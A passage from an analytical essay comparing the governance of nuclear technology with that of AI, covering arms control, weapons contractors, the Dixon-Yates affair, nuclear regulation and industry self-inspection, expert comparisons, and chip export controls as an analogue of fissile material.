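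Authorities therefore became much better at seeing what others were building, but they started badly. Three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, American intelligence analysts still gave mid-1953 as its most likely date. And seeing a programme didn't always make it possible to stop it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

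### Shared interests and their limits

The superpowers agreed on some things while they remained enemies, including the need to stop the bomb from spreading. Each would have liked to be the only nuclear power, Allison explains, but preferred two nuclear powers to many. Each also wanted the other's government to keep firm control of its weapons, since a launch by a rogue Soviet officer would kill just as many Americans as one ordered from Moscow. The United States even shared its technology for locking nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, according to Trager.

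Governments took a long time to act on these interests. The first test-ban treaty came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Limits on the American and Soviet arsenals came in 1972. They restricted launchers, but each missile could carry several warheads, and the world's stockpile kept growing until it peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. American contractors made money from the build-up, but the Soviet Union, which had no private arms companies, had the larger arsenal by then.

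The total has since fallen by more than four-fifths, to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Much of the fall came from dismantling old American and Russian weapons. The number available for use has started to rise again. The country estimates in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) show where:

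| Country | Available for use, January 2025 | Available for use, January 2026 | Total including retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
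| **World** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

Nine nuclear-armed states is a success compared with the 25 to 30 that Kennedy predicted by the 1970s. Allison gives much of the credit to American policy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty probably helped, but some countries may never have wanted a bomb, and others had an ally's weapons to protect them. Four of the nine are outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

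Nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, has largely broken down. Russia stopped allowing inspections and exchanging data under the New START treaty in February 2023, though it said it would respect the treaty's limits, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The treaty, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer didn't include verification. Donald Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

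American officials complain that New START left out shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has more. Trump also wants a new treaty that includes China. China replies that the two countries with the most warheads should cut first. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. This fits Allison's account fairly well, since a country that is catching up doesn't share the leaders' interest in freezing the race.

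The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) casts doubt on this promise because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. There are still no negotiations on cuts. In May, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

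Some nuclear states are also disclosing less about their arsenals. Britain has stopped publishing the size of its arsenal, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that without shared information each side may plan for the worst. Companies didn't cause any of these setbacks. On the test of agreement between rivals, state ownership made it clear who had to sign a treaty, but rivals had no reason to sign until they saw a common danger, and state ownership hasn't kept them to their agreements since.

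### Independent of whom?

Congress considered the independence of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, but it worried more about military influence than commercial influence. It rejected an earlier bill, which the Army had helped to draft, after scientists campaigned against giving the military so much power. The Atomic Energy Act barred the AEC's commissioners from any other business or employment, and a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. These were serious protections against outside pressure, but the ban on other work did not itself prohibit commissioners from owning shares.

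These controls did little about pressure from inside the government. The AEC had to promote nuclear technology as well as control it, and the president who could halt weapons production also directed the arms race. Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge either of them. For instance, the public didn't see the engineer's 1969 assessment of the Goldsboro accident until 2013. The nuclear state does poorly on the test of independence, even without considering the private firms that ran its plants.

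## The nuclear record: contractors, exporters and conflicted advisers

The US government owned its weapons factories, but private companies built and ran most of them. DuPont, a chemical manufacturer, built the reactors at Hanford in Washington State that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The company wanted neither profit nor patents. General Groves recalls in his memoir, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, that the contract included a one-dollar fee "for purely legal reasons".

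Critics called arms makers "merchants of death" for profiting from the First World War, and in 1934 a Senate committee questioned members of the du Pont family. When the AEC wanted a plant to make material for hydrogen bombs in 1950, DuPont was reluctant, partly because it feared the label would return, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*. It accepted after officials assured it that the project was vital, and Time again put its fee at a dollar.

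At Hanford the government paid all the costs and accepted responsibility for the unusual hazards, so DuPont could neither profit from the work nor lose much from an accident. Other contractors charged fees, often under "cost-plus" contracts. Suppose the government expects a plant to cost $100 million and agrees to a fixed fee of $4 million. If the contractor spends $120 million, it receives $124 million, and if it spends $90 million, it receives $94 million. Its profit is the same either way, so it has little reason to cut costs, whether by avoiding waste or by leaving out a safety valve. It also can't make extra plutonium and sell it abroad, because the government owns the product and is the only customer. Unlike a fixed-fee contractor, an AI company keeps whatever it saves on testing and earns more from each new customer.

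The contractors still had commercial interests. A bigger project could bring a bigger fee, and experience in one job helped to win the next. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946 and also got a government-funded laboratory for reactor research. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) lists Westinghouse, Monsanto and Convair among the other companies that entered reactor work after the war, notably through projects to build nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft. The National Academies describe a type of contract with somewhat stronger incentives, in which the contractor earns a base fee plus a performance fee for meeting defined goals, though the government still chooses those goals.

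The factories polluted even though profit incentives were weak. Hanford's managers stored radioactive waste in underground tanks, many of which leaked, and secrecy kept people nearby from learning the extent of the pollution until the 1980s. The AEC began closing reactors in the 1960s because it had more plutonium than it needed. Local contractors, shopkeepers, unions and politicians fought to keep them open, but the AEC closed most of them.

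### Arms makers and the missile gap

On 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office, Dwight Eisenhower warned Americans about what he called the "military-industrial complex". In the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he describes a permanent arms industry as necessary but new to the country, and tells the government to guard against its unwarranted influence, "whether sought or unsought". A speechwriter added that phrase to avoid accusing arms makers of a deliberate plot, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*. Eisenhower wrote more bluntly in his memoirs that companies lobbied for more spending because they liked the profits, and that members of Congress defended any factory or base that brought jobs to their districts.

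Eisenhower had recently faced claims of a "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, met the head of the CIA to argue that the agency was underestimating Soviet progress. He brought his former assistant Thomas Lanphier, by then a senior executive at Convair, which made America's first long-range missile, the Atlas. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that when Symington took the same complaint to the president, Eisenhower said Lanphier couldn't have seen fully evaluated intelligence, and recalled that analysts had badly overestimated Soviet bombers two years earlier.

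The CIA had counted six test launches of Soviet intercontinental missiles. In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington cited two sources whose figures implied 55 to 80 long-range tests. But he also reported the CIA's own forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 operational missiles by 1960 or 1961, against an American plan for 24 in 1960. The Soviet Union had four in 1961, as the journalist Fred Kaplan explains in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. So the official forecast was already more than a hundred times too high before anyone from Convair complained that the CIA was too cautious.

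Historians mostly blame other causes for the missile gap myth. The United States had no spy satellites until 1960, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lied about his missiles to hide his weakness. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that high estimates helped the Air Force ask for more weapons and helped Democrats attack a Republican president, though it finds their motives hard to establish. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, later joked on a White House recording that he had helped spread the myth.

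Eisenhower's circle attributed a larger role in the missile scare to contractors. Time reported that the president privately suspected missile makers of stirring up demand, and one of his speechwriters recalled a network linking the Air Force, its suppliers and the members of Congress whose districts gained from the contracts. Lanphier's meeting proves that a supplier had access to the head of the CIA, but there is little evidence that suppliers created the scare. Kaplan notes that CIA analysts, who had no missile budget to protect as the Air Force did, eventually discredited it. Even they were slow to accept how few missiles the Soviet Union had, because they had assumed it was preparing to strike first.

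### The Dixon-Yates affair

A clearer case of private interest inside the nuclear programme concerned electricity. Making bomb material required a great deal of power, and the AEC bought much of it from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company. In 1953 the TVA wanted to build a power station to serve Memphis. Eisenhower preferred private power, so his budget director refused to fund it. Officials instead looked for a private company to build a station near Memphis and sell its electricity to the AEC. The AEC would have this electricity delivered to the TVA to replace the power it used elsewhere. Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates, who ran two large utility groups, offered to build the station.

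The Budget Bureau's adviser on the deal was Adolphe Wenzell, a vice president of the investment bank First Boston. He worked part-time for travel expenses and $10 a day, while First Boston kept paying his salary and a bonus for business he brought in. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co* (1961) describes how he mixed the two jobs. In February 1954 Dixon asked him, as a personal favour, what interest rate the project would have to pay. Wenzell got the answer from his colleagues at the bank and wrote it up on First Boston's letterhead, and Dixon and Yates based their offer on it. When government analysts found that the offer would cost over $7 million a year more than the TVA's own station, Wenzell edited the companies' draft reply.

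Dixon's lawyer was the first to warn that First Boston would probably get the job of raising the money, and that people might then say Wenzell had used his government post to win the business. First Boston's lawyers told Wenzell to resign from the government immediately and in writing. He never resigned, but stopped his government work in April, at about the time Dixon and Yates submitted a second offer. On the day the AEC received that offer, he attended a meeting as a First Boston executive, where Dixon and Yates asked the bank for a financing plan. First Boston and another bank, Lehman Brothers, later agreed to split the fee. First Boston then decided to charge nothing, but announced this only in February 1955, the day after a senator attacked Wenzell's role in a speech.

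The AEC signed the contract in November 1954, apparently without knowing that Wenzell had helped the companies while working for the government. Memphis then decided to build its own power station, and Eisenhower cancelled the contract in July 1955. When the AEC refused to pay compensation, the companies sued, and a lower court awarded them almost $1.9 million. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three on 9 January 1961, eight days before Eisenhower's farewell address.

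Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for the majority that federal law forbade anyone to do business for the government if they might benefit financially from the outcome. The government didn't have to prove corruption or even a loss, because the law covered "what might have happened". It didn't matter that Wenzell's superiors knew about his job at the bank, since superiors may fail to see a conflict of interest or may share it. The Court refused to enforce the contract because corruption is hard to detect, and punishing only the adviser would leave the public paying for a tainted deal.

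Justice John Harlan, dissenting, argued that First Boston had no agreement with Dixon and Yates while Wenzell was advising the government, so any favour Wenzell did them could have benefited a rival bank. Harlan also thought that a rule based on likely future gains would leave honest advisers unsure what was legal. That worry is reasonable in other cases, but Wenzell had several clear warnings. Harlan said the government had implicitly conceded that the contract was fair, while the majority said the lower court's findings did not settle whether it was. The affair is therefore strong evidence that conflicts of interest reached the nuclear programme, but it does little to show that they harmed it.

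In 1962 Congress replaced the statute with one that allows ethics waivers, which are written permissions for officials to act on matters affecting their own finances. Some present-day advisers on AI have held these waivers.

### Promoter and regulator

The AEC's double role became harder in 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to operate reactors under licence and told the agency both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. Two years later the AEC's expert safety committee warned that it did not have enough evidence to say that a proposed experimental reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC withheld the report from the public and gave the company a construction permit. Trade unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

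Electricity companies were also nervous about paying for an accident. A 1957 AEC study estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, while private insurers would cover only $60 million. That year Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the companies' liability at the combined $560 million, or 8% of the possible damage. Shavell's electricity company escapes the full cost of a disaster because it goes bankrupt, but Congress limited these companies' liability by law because it wanted the industry to exist.

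By the early 1970s some AEC researchers doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the agency of playing down their concerns. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and weapons production. The AEC's conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power was a major reason for the split, but the 1973 oil crisis also contributed, because Presidents Nixon and Ford wanted one agency to develop new energy sources.

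A regulator whose only job is to regulate can still be too considerate of the companies it oversees. In 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but let the owner keep running it until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with making several nuclear plants listen to workers who reported problems, but argues that the agency may treat its own staff's warnings at least as badly as those plants had.

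Presidents can also pressure the NRC. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered it to speed up licensing and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as the risks. The order brings back part of the promotional role that Congress removed in 1974. Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners the next month.

### Selling the means to make bombs

Companies that sold reactors abroad earned more when the technology spread, an incentive that fixed-fee weapons work avoided. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are more dangerous exports than power reactors, which don't give a country a bomb on their own. Enrichment plants can make weapons-grade uranium, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel.

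India's route to a bomb began with aid more than commerce. In the 1950s Canada helped India build a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them peacefully, but the agreements didn't provide for international inspections. India then built a reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and in May 1974 exploded a device that it described as peaceful. Canada and the United States had given their help without needing companies to lobby for it, because they wanted influence in a large country that belonged to neither side in the Cold War.

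Commercial rivalry is easier to see in West Germany's deal with Brazil the following year. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor, but the US government wouldn't let it offer enrichment or reprocessing technology. West Germany offered both, along with up to eight reactors from a Siemens subsidiary that needed foreign orders. France meanwhile approved the sale of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, both interested in making bombs.

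Governments approved and promoted all these deals. In France, the state owned much of the nuclear industry, but public ownership did not remove the incentive to sell. Orders brought jobs, exports and prestige, so ministers wanted them much as shareholders did.

American pressure stopped the sale to South Korea in 1976. France withdrew from the sale to Pakistan in 1978, after French engineers had handed over most of the plans. West Germany refused to abandon its deal with Brazil but promised not to sell any more reprocessing plants. Brazil completed only one of the German reactors, in 2000, and never built a bomb. The German enrichment method worked poorly, and Brazil's navy developed a different one in secret.

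India's test persuaded exporters that they needed common rules. Seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1977 the enlarged group had agreed to require safeguards on a list of exports and to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. A government could now refuse a dangerous order with less fear that a rival would fill it. Current US controls on chip exports face the same problem whenever another country can supply the buyer.

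The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules had gaps. Until 1992, members could supply a country that kept some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors. No treaty backs the group, and it has no power to punish anyone. In 2008 the United States persuaded members to exempt India from the stricter rule, though India had tested more bombs since the group was founded and still hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted a partner against China, and reactor makers in several countries hoped for Indian orders.

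Pakistan's main route to a bomb avoided these rules. In the early 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that served Urenco, an enrichment business created by the British, Dutch and West German governments. In 1975 he returned to Pakistan with stolen designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan then bought centrifuge parts from European companies. Export lists often covered complete centrifuges but left out valves, steel tubes and other components, so suppliers could profit from selling these parts without breaking the law.

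From the late 1980s Khan and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The group hired a factory in Malaysia to make thousands of parts for Libya, which also received a bomb design. In October 2003 Western officials intercepted a ship carrying some of the parts. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

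Khan's foreign partners helped spread nuclear technology mainly for money, but Khan himself ran a government laboratory, and people still dispute how much Pakistan's generals knew. Governments also had political reasons to be lenient. In the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan despite evidence of its bomb programme, because it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. That alliance helped to protect the programme from which Khan's network grew. Khan's customers needed factories full of precision parts, and investigators could intercept those parts, whereas someone who steals an AI model needs only enough computers to run it.

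### How reactor owners came to inspect one another

Profit could also make companies stricter with each other. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes caused part of a reactor to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the owners of other reactors feared that the public and regulators would turn against all of them. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every American nuclear power plant.

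Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, attributes this to money. Liability law made reactor owners one another's insurers by requiring all of them to contribute to the damages after a serious accident. But in 1979 the maximum contribution was only $5 million per reactor, so fear of losing public support and operating licences probably mattered more. Congress has since raised the limit to well over $100 million.

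INPO's inspectors include experienced staff on loan from other plants, who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. They grade each plant, and at a private annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare. Bad grades can also raise insurance premiums. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant would find it almost impossible to get insurance without it.

Embarrassment among colleagues didn't always work. INPO spent years criticising the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and its managers did little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leaders were at fault, and top executives soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who described reactor owners as hostages of each other in his 1994 history of INPO, treats the NRC's power as essential to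 INPO's success. Devanney considers NRC inspectors inept and gives INPO the credit. Peach Bottom supports Rees, because INPO had identified the trouble but the owner acted only after the government closed the plant.

Other conditions helped. The industry had only a few dozen owners, and each already needed a licence. They ran similar reactors, so an engineer from one plant could judge another plant. Because most had a local monopoly on selling electricity, they could share safety lessons without losing customers.

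Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period. Jackson (1996) praised INPO's work to its member companies in *Enhancing Performance in a Time of Change* while she headed the NRC. The two organisations also prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together. The NRC explained in an earlier edition that plant owners bear the main responsibility for safety and should describe what they do. That is sensible, but it lets the industry help write the official account of its own safety. INPO keeps its detailed plant reports confidential, so the public can't easily check them.

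In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends that AI companies follow the example of the nuclear industry, where he thinks, as in AI, an accident at one company hurts them all. A disaster at one AI company could certainly damage the reputation of the rest, but they compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident might send business their way. No American law makes them pay for each other's disasters, and they have no equivalent of the NRC's operating licences or the inspectors it stations permanently at every nuclear power plant.

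## Expert comparisons: is the obstacle the owners or the technology?

Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons often mention that private companies lead AI development. But most of the other differences they list concern the technology, and these would remain even if governments owned every AI laboratory.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the wider web for works in English, then followed up their references. She left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory closely, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons. These rules suited her aim of collecting lessons, but they favoured writers who think the nuclear record has something to teach, so the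 review can't show how many experts reject the comparison.

The 43 works address four problems. Some study how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its first years. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers shouldn't count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety research, because rivals would soon learn the key ideas. Others deal with international strategy. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other, and they doubt that the AI powers will agree on much until those powers also see a benefit in restraint.

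Writers on international institutions often consider the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, though most also stress its limits. The most hopeful works are about domestic safety rules. They propose that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that their risks fall below a set level, and one draws on nuclear liability law for ways to insure against an AI disaster. Private companies own most American reactors, so nuclear safety regulation and liability law already deal with private owners.

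Critics often object that the two technologies are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that people can learn from the differences. A government that works out why the methods for inspecting uranium wouldn't work on software learns something about what to try instead. Scholars can also borrow well-developed theories of deterrence from the nuclear field, and remind politicians that their predecessors seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international authority. This is a good defence of studying the analogy, but it sets a low bar, because researchers could learn something from the failure of almost any comparison. It also doesn't establish which of the differences makes AI hard to govern.

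### What is on the lists

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with older weapons on eight dimensions. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and these ratings come from the version of November 2026:

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
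| Overlap of military and economic motives | Mainly military, with a large civilian industry | Mainly military, with a civilian power industry | Both motives together |
| Separating civilian from military uses | Limited | Limited, but enrichment is partly observable | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Observable materials | Difficult, but large-scale computing is partly observable |
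| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed | Low, because AI brings prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copying and using them |
| Time available | Decades before a full treaty | Decades before a full treaty | Possibly less |

Dasdan describes the ratings as a personal qualitative assessment. The last row is particularly weak because it compares the time governments took to agree on treaties with a guess about a period that hasn't ended.

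The main argument is that AI development has both a commercial and a military motive, and either would sustain it if governments restrained the other. Companies would still compete for customers if the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of their weapons, and armed forces would still want better systems if the companies agreed to slow down. The bomb had mostly military value, so governments that settled their military rivalry had solved most of the problem.

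This is a strong argument, but state owners can have economic motives too. A government that owned its country's AI laboratories would still want faster growth and more exports, just as French ministers wanted their largely state-owned nuclear industry to win reactor orders abroad.

Dasdan's eight dimensions don't include ownership itself. Other lists include it, usually as one item among several. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), chart ten ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, and private leadership is one of them. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* gives ten reasons why AI that is smarter than people would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. Only one is directly about owners, namely that no venture-backed companies are multiplying the world's nuclear stockpile by ten every year.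 Most of the others concern the technology. For instance, nuclear weapons don't improve themselves or make plans of their own. Ownership is also one of the three main differences that Kissinger and Allison name, and one of the five that Hatz finds recurring in the works she reviewed.

Counting the differences doesn't show how much each one matters, since one could outweigh the other nine. The experts can't measure this either, because the two cases differ in many ways at once. They also have no control group, since no private industry has built nuclear bombs and no state monopoly has built the leading AI models. Hatz notes that several of the scholars she reviewed admit this weakness. The experts can still explain how a particular difference makes control harder, which lets us ask whether a change of owner would help.

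### The case against private ownership

In February 2026 more than sixty specialists in nuclear policy, AI and national security met in Washington to compare the two technologies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises their discussion and calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Participants said that the government led nuclear weapons research but has limited direct influence over what AI companies develop. They suggested relying partly on existing corporate law and on tort law, which lets injured people sue. But lawsuits are a poor deterrent when the possible harm far exceeds what a company is worth.

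The participants also said that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers often don't understand how nuclear forces operate. In the 1940s, the government had hired the people who understood the bomb, so it could ask them. Today most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that a regulator would oversee.

Klyman and Piliero put more weight on decentralisation. By their count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Governments therefore have no monopoly on the chips, talent or scientific knowledge, and record investment gave companies more reason than ever to look for loopholes in export controls. The figures show both that most developers are private and that there are many of them. These are separate points, since a single private monopoly might be easier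 to supervise than fifty state laboratories in twenty countries.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the narrower argument in AI Frontiers that companies have an incentive to make their models widely available, which makes it harder to stop the models from spreading. Profit does encourage wider use, but it less clearly encourages the spread of copies. A company that runs a model on its own computers and charges for access can watch for misuse and cut people off, and it has good reason to guard the model, since anyone with a copy could stop paying. A company that lets people download its model gives up that control for good, but it may also do this for profit, to attract developers or weaken a rival that charges.

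Gibbons compares AI chief executives with a president who alone can order a nuclear strike. Gibbons also quotes two experts who argue in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, general-purpose system that other people can improve. Their criticism is more fundamental than the comparison with the president because it concerns what happens after a company releases a model and no longer controls it.

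How much private ownership matters depends partly on what AI is. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* argues that the state must have a monopoly on the use of force, and that conflict between states and corporations is inevitable. If AI is a weapon, this is a powerful argument against private ownership. Horowitz and Kahn answer that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that the better regulatory models are bodies that set standards for ordinary uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. On this view, private ownership is no stranger for AI than for aircraft. Both descriptions fit some uses, since the same AI model may help one customer write letters and another attack a power grid.

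CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* objects to the nuclear analogy for a different reason, warning that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, still prefer nuclear arms control as a guide for military AI, because no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers finding ways to check on each other. That defence applies best to treaties between states and less well to companies. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent, and harder, than building international frameworks.

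### If governments owned every laboratory

Suppose that every government took over the AI laboratories on its territory tomorrow. At least four obstacles would remain.

An AI model would still be software, which people can copy. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union had to make the plutonium before it could test one. A spy who stole a finished model would have the working product.

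Most uses of AI would still be civilian. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear technology has fairly clear boundaries between civilian and weapons uses, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or a plant for extracting plutonium. The United States uses this distinction in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly fifty countries. An AI model has no such boundary, because one that helps chemists design a medicine could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, whoever owns it. A health ministry would want the medicine as much as any drug company would.

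AI would still become more capable gradually. Horowitz and Kahn observe that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so a treaty can forbid countries to acquire any. An AI model's usefulness depends on how well it performs, so negotiators would have to choose a level of performance to forbid, defend it against people who thought it too high or too low, and revise it as they learned more. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but a treaty would then have to stop development before anyone reached a threshold that nobody had yet observed.

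Finally, inspectors would still have no instrument to measure the harm an AI model might do. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that they did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Experts from both sides could check such a reading against an agreed standard. Researchers are trying to understand AI models by studying their internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz don't think these methods are mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

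Public ownership would change other things, probably commercial release most of all. A company normally has to let people use its model to earn money from it, whereas a government could keep a dangerous model inside a laboratory indefinitely. But it might not want to. The US military built GPS and then opened it to civilians because the public benefits were so large.

Investors would also lose their influence. OpenAI has since replaced its capped-profit structure and become a public benefit corporation, which Dasdan reads as a sign of strong pressure to raise money for computing. The legislature that funds a state laboratory doesn't usually expect a financial return, but it may expect the laboratory to beat a foreign rival, which could hurry the work just as much.

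Public ownership's effect on secrecy is harder to predict. A government has a right to inspect its own laboratory, but it may need a new law to enter a private one and see what the company treats as a trade secret. However, public ownership could also make it harder for rival governments to see enough of each other's work to trust each other. Companies sell access to their models abroad, so foreign officials can often test the latest ones, whereas a defence ministry would probably classify them.

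A state laboratory also could not donate to election campaigns, so it would have one less way to influence politics. But public bodies can still press for bigger budgets, as the US Air Force did during the missile-gap scare.

Ownership therefore seems to matter most within a country, where it affects how easily a government can stop a laboratory and how independent the overseer is. The technology matters more between countries, because rivals would have trouble defining what to ban and checking for cheating no matter who owned the laboratories.

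But ownership is partly a result of the technology. Only governments had a use for an atomic bomb, so companies had no market for one. AI has customers in almost every business, and investors were willing to pay for it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion, while investment in AI data centres exceeds $400 billion. Nuclear technology followed the same pattern when it became commercially useful. Congress opened reactors to private companies nine years after Hiroshima. A government that nationalised AI today would face the same demand from companies to be let back in.

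As with AI, private companies own much of the civilian industry that could make chemical or biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets international inspectors visit declared factories, and the American chemical industry's main trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify it, so private ownership doesn't make inspection impossible. The treaty on biological weapons has no system of verification. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for one, partly to protect the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies and partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheating, so both ownership and the technology were obstacles. Neither treaty is a close match for AI. Dasdan rates the strategic value of these weapons as limited, so governments gave up much less by renouncing them than they would by renouncing advanced AI.

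### Chips in place of uranium

Chips are the nearest thing in AI to a material that inspectors can count. Developers need very large numbers of them to train a frontier model, and only a few companies can make the best ones. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture but depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero add that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that chips give governments a means of control that they lack over data and algorithms, which aren't physical and don't come from a few factories.

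Chips can partly fill the role of fissile material in two of the four tests of control. Records of chip sales and visits to data centres could help an authority see who is able to train a powerful model. Refusing to supply chips could stop a developer or at least slow it down. Neither measure depends on who owns the laboratories, because a ministry would need the same chips as a company.

But chips differ from uranium in several ways. They aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find them with a radiation detector, and Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China. The number of chips needed for a given result also falls as developers improve their methods. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips this year and the number halves each year. After three years it takes 12,500, and an inspector who checks only sites with more than 50,000 chips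 will miss it. Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but the savings have been far smaller.

Sastry and colleagues identify a more serious difference between chips and fissile material. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, so a country that controls the material controls the number of bombs. Once somebody releases or steals a trained AI model, other people can copy it without repeating the training and run it on far fewer chips than the training required. Controls on chips therefore work best before a model exists, and they can do little to recover it once copies have spread.

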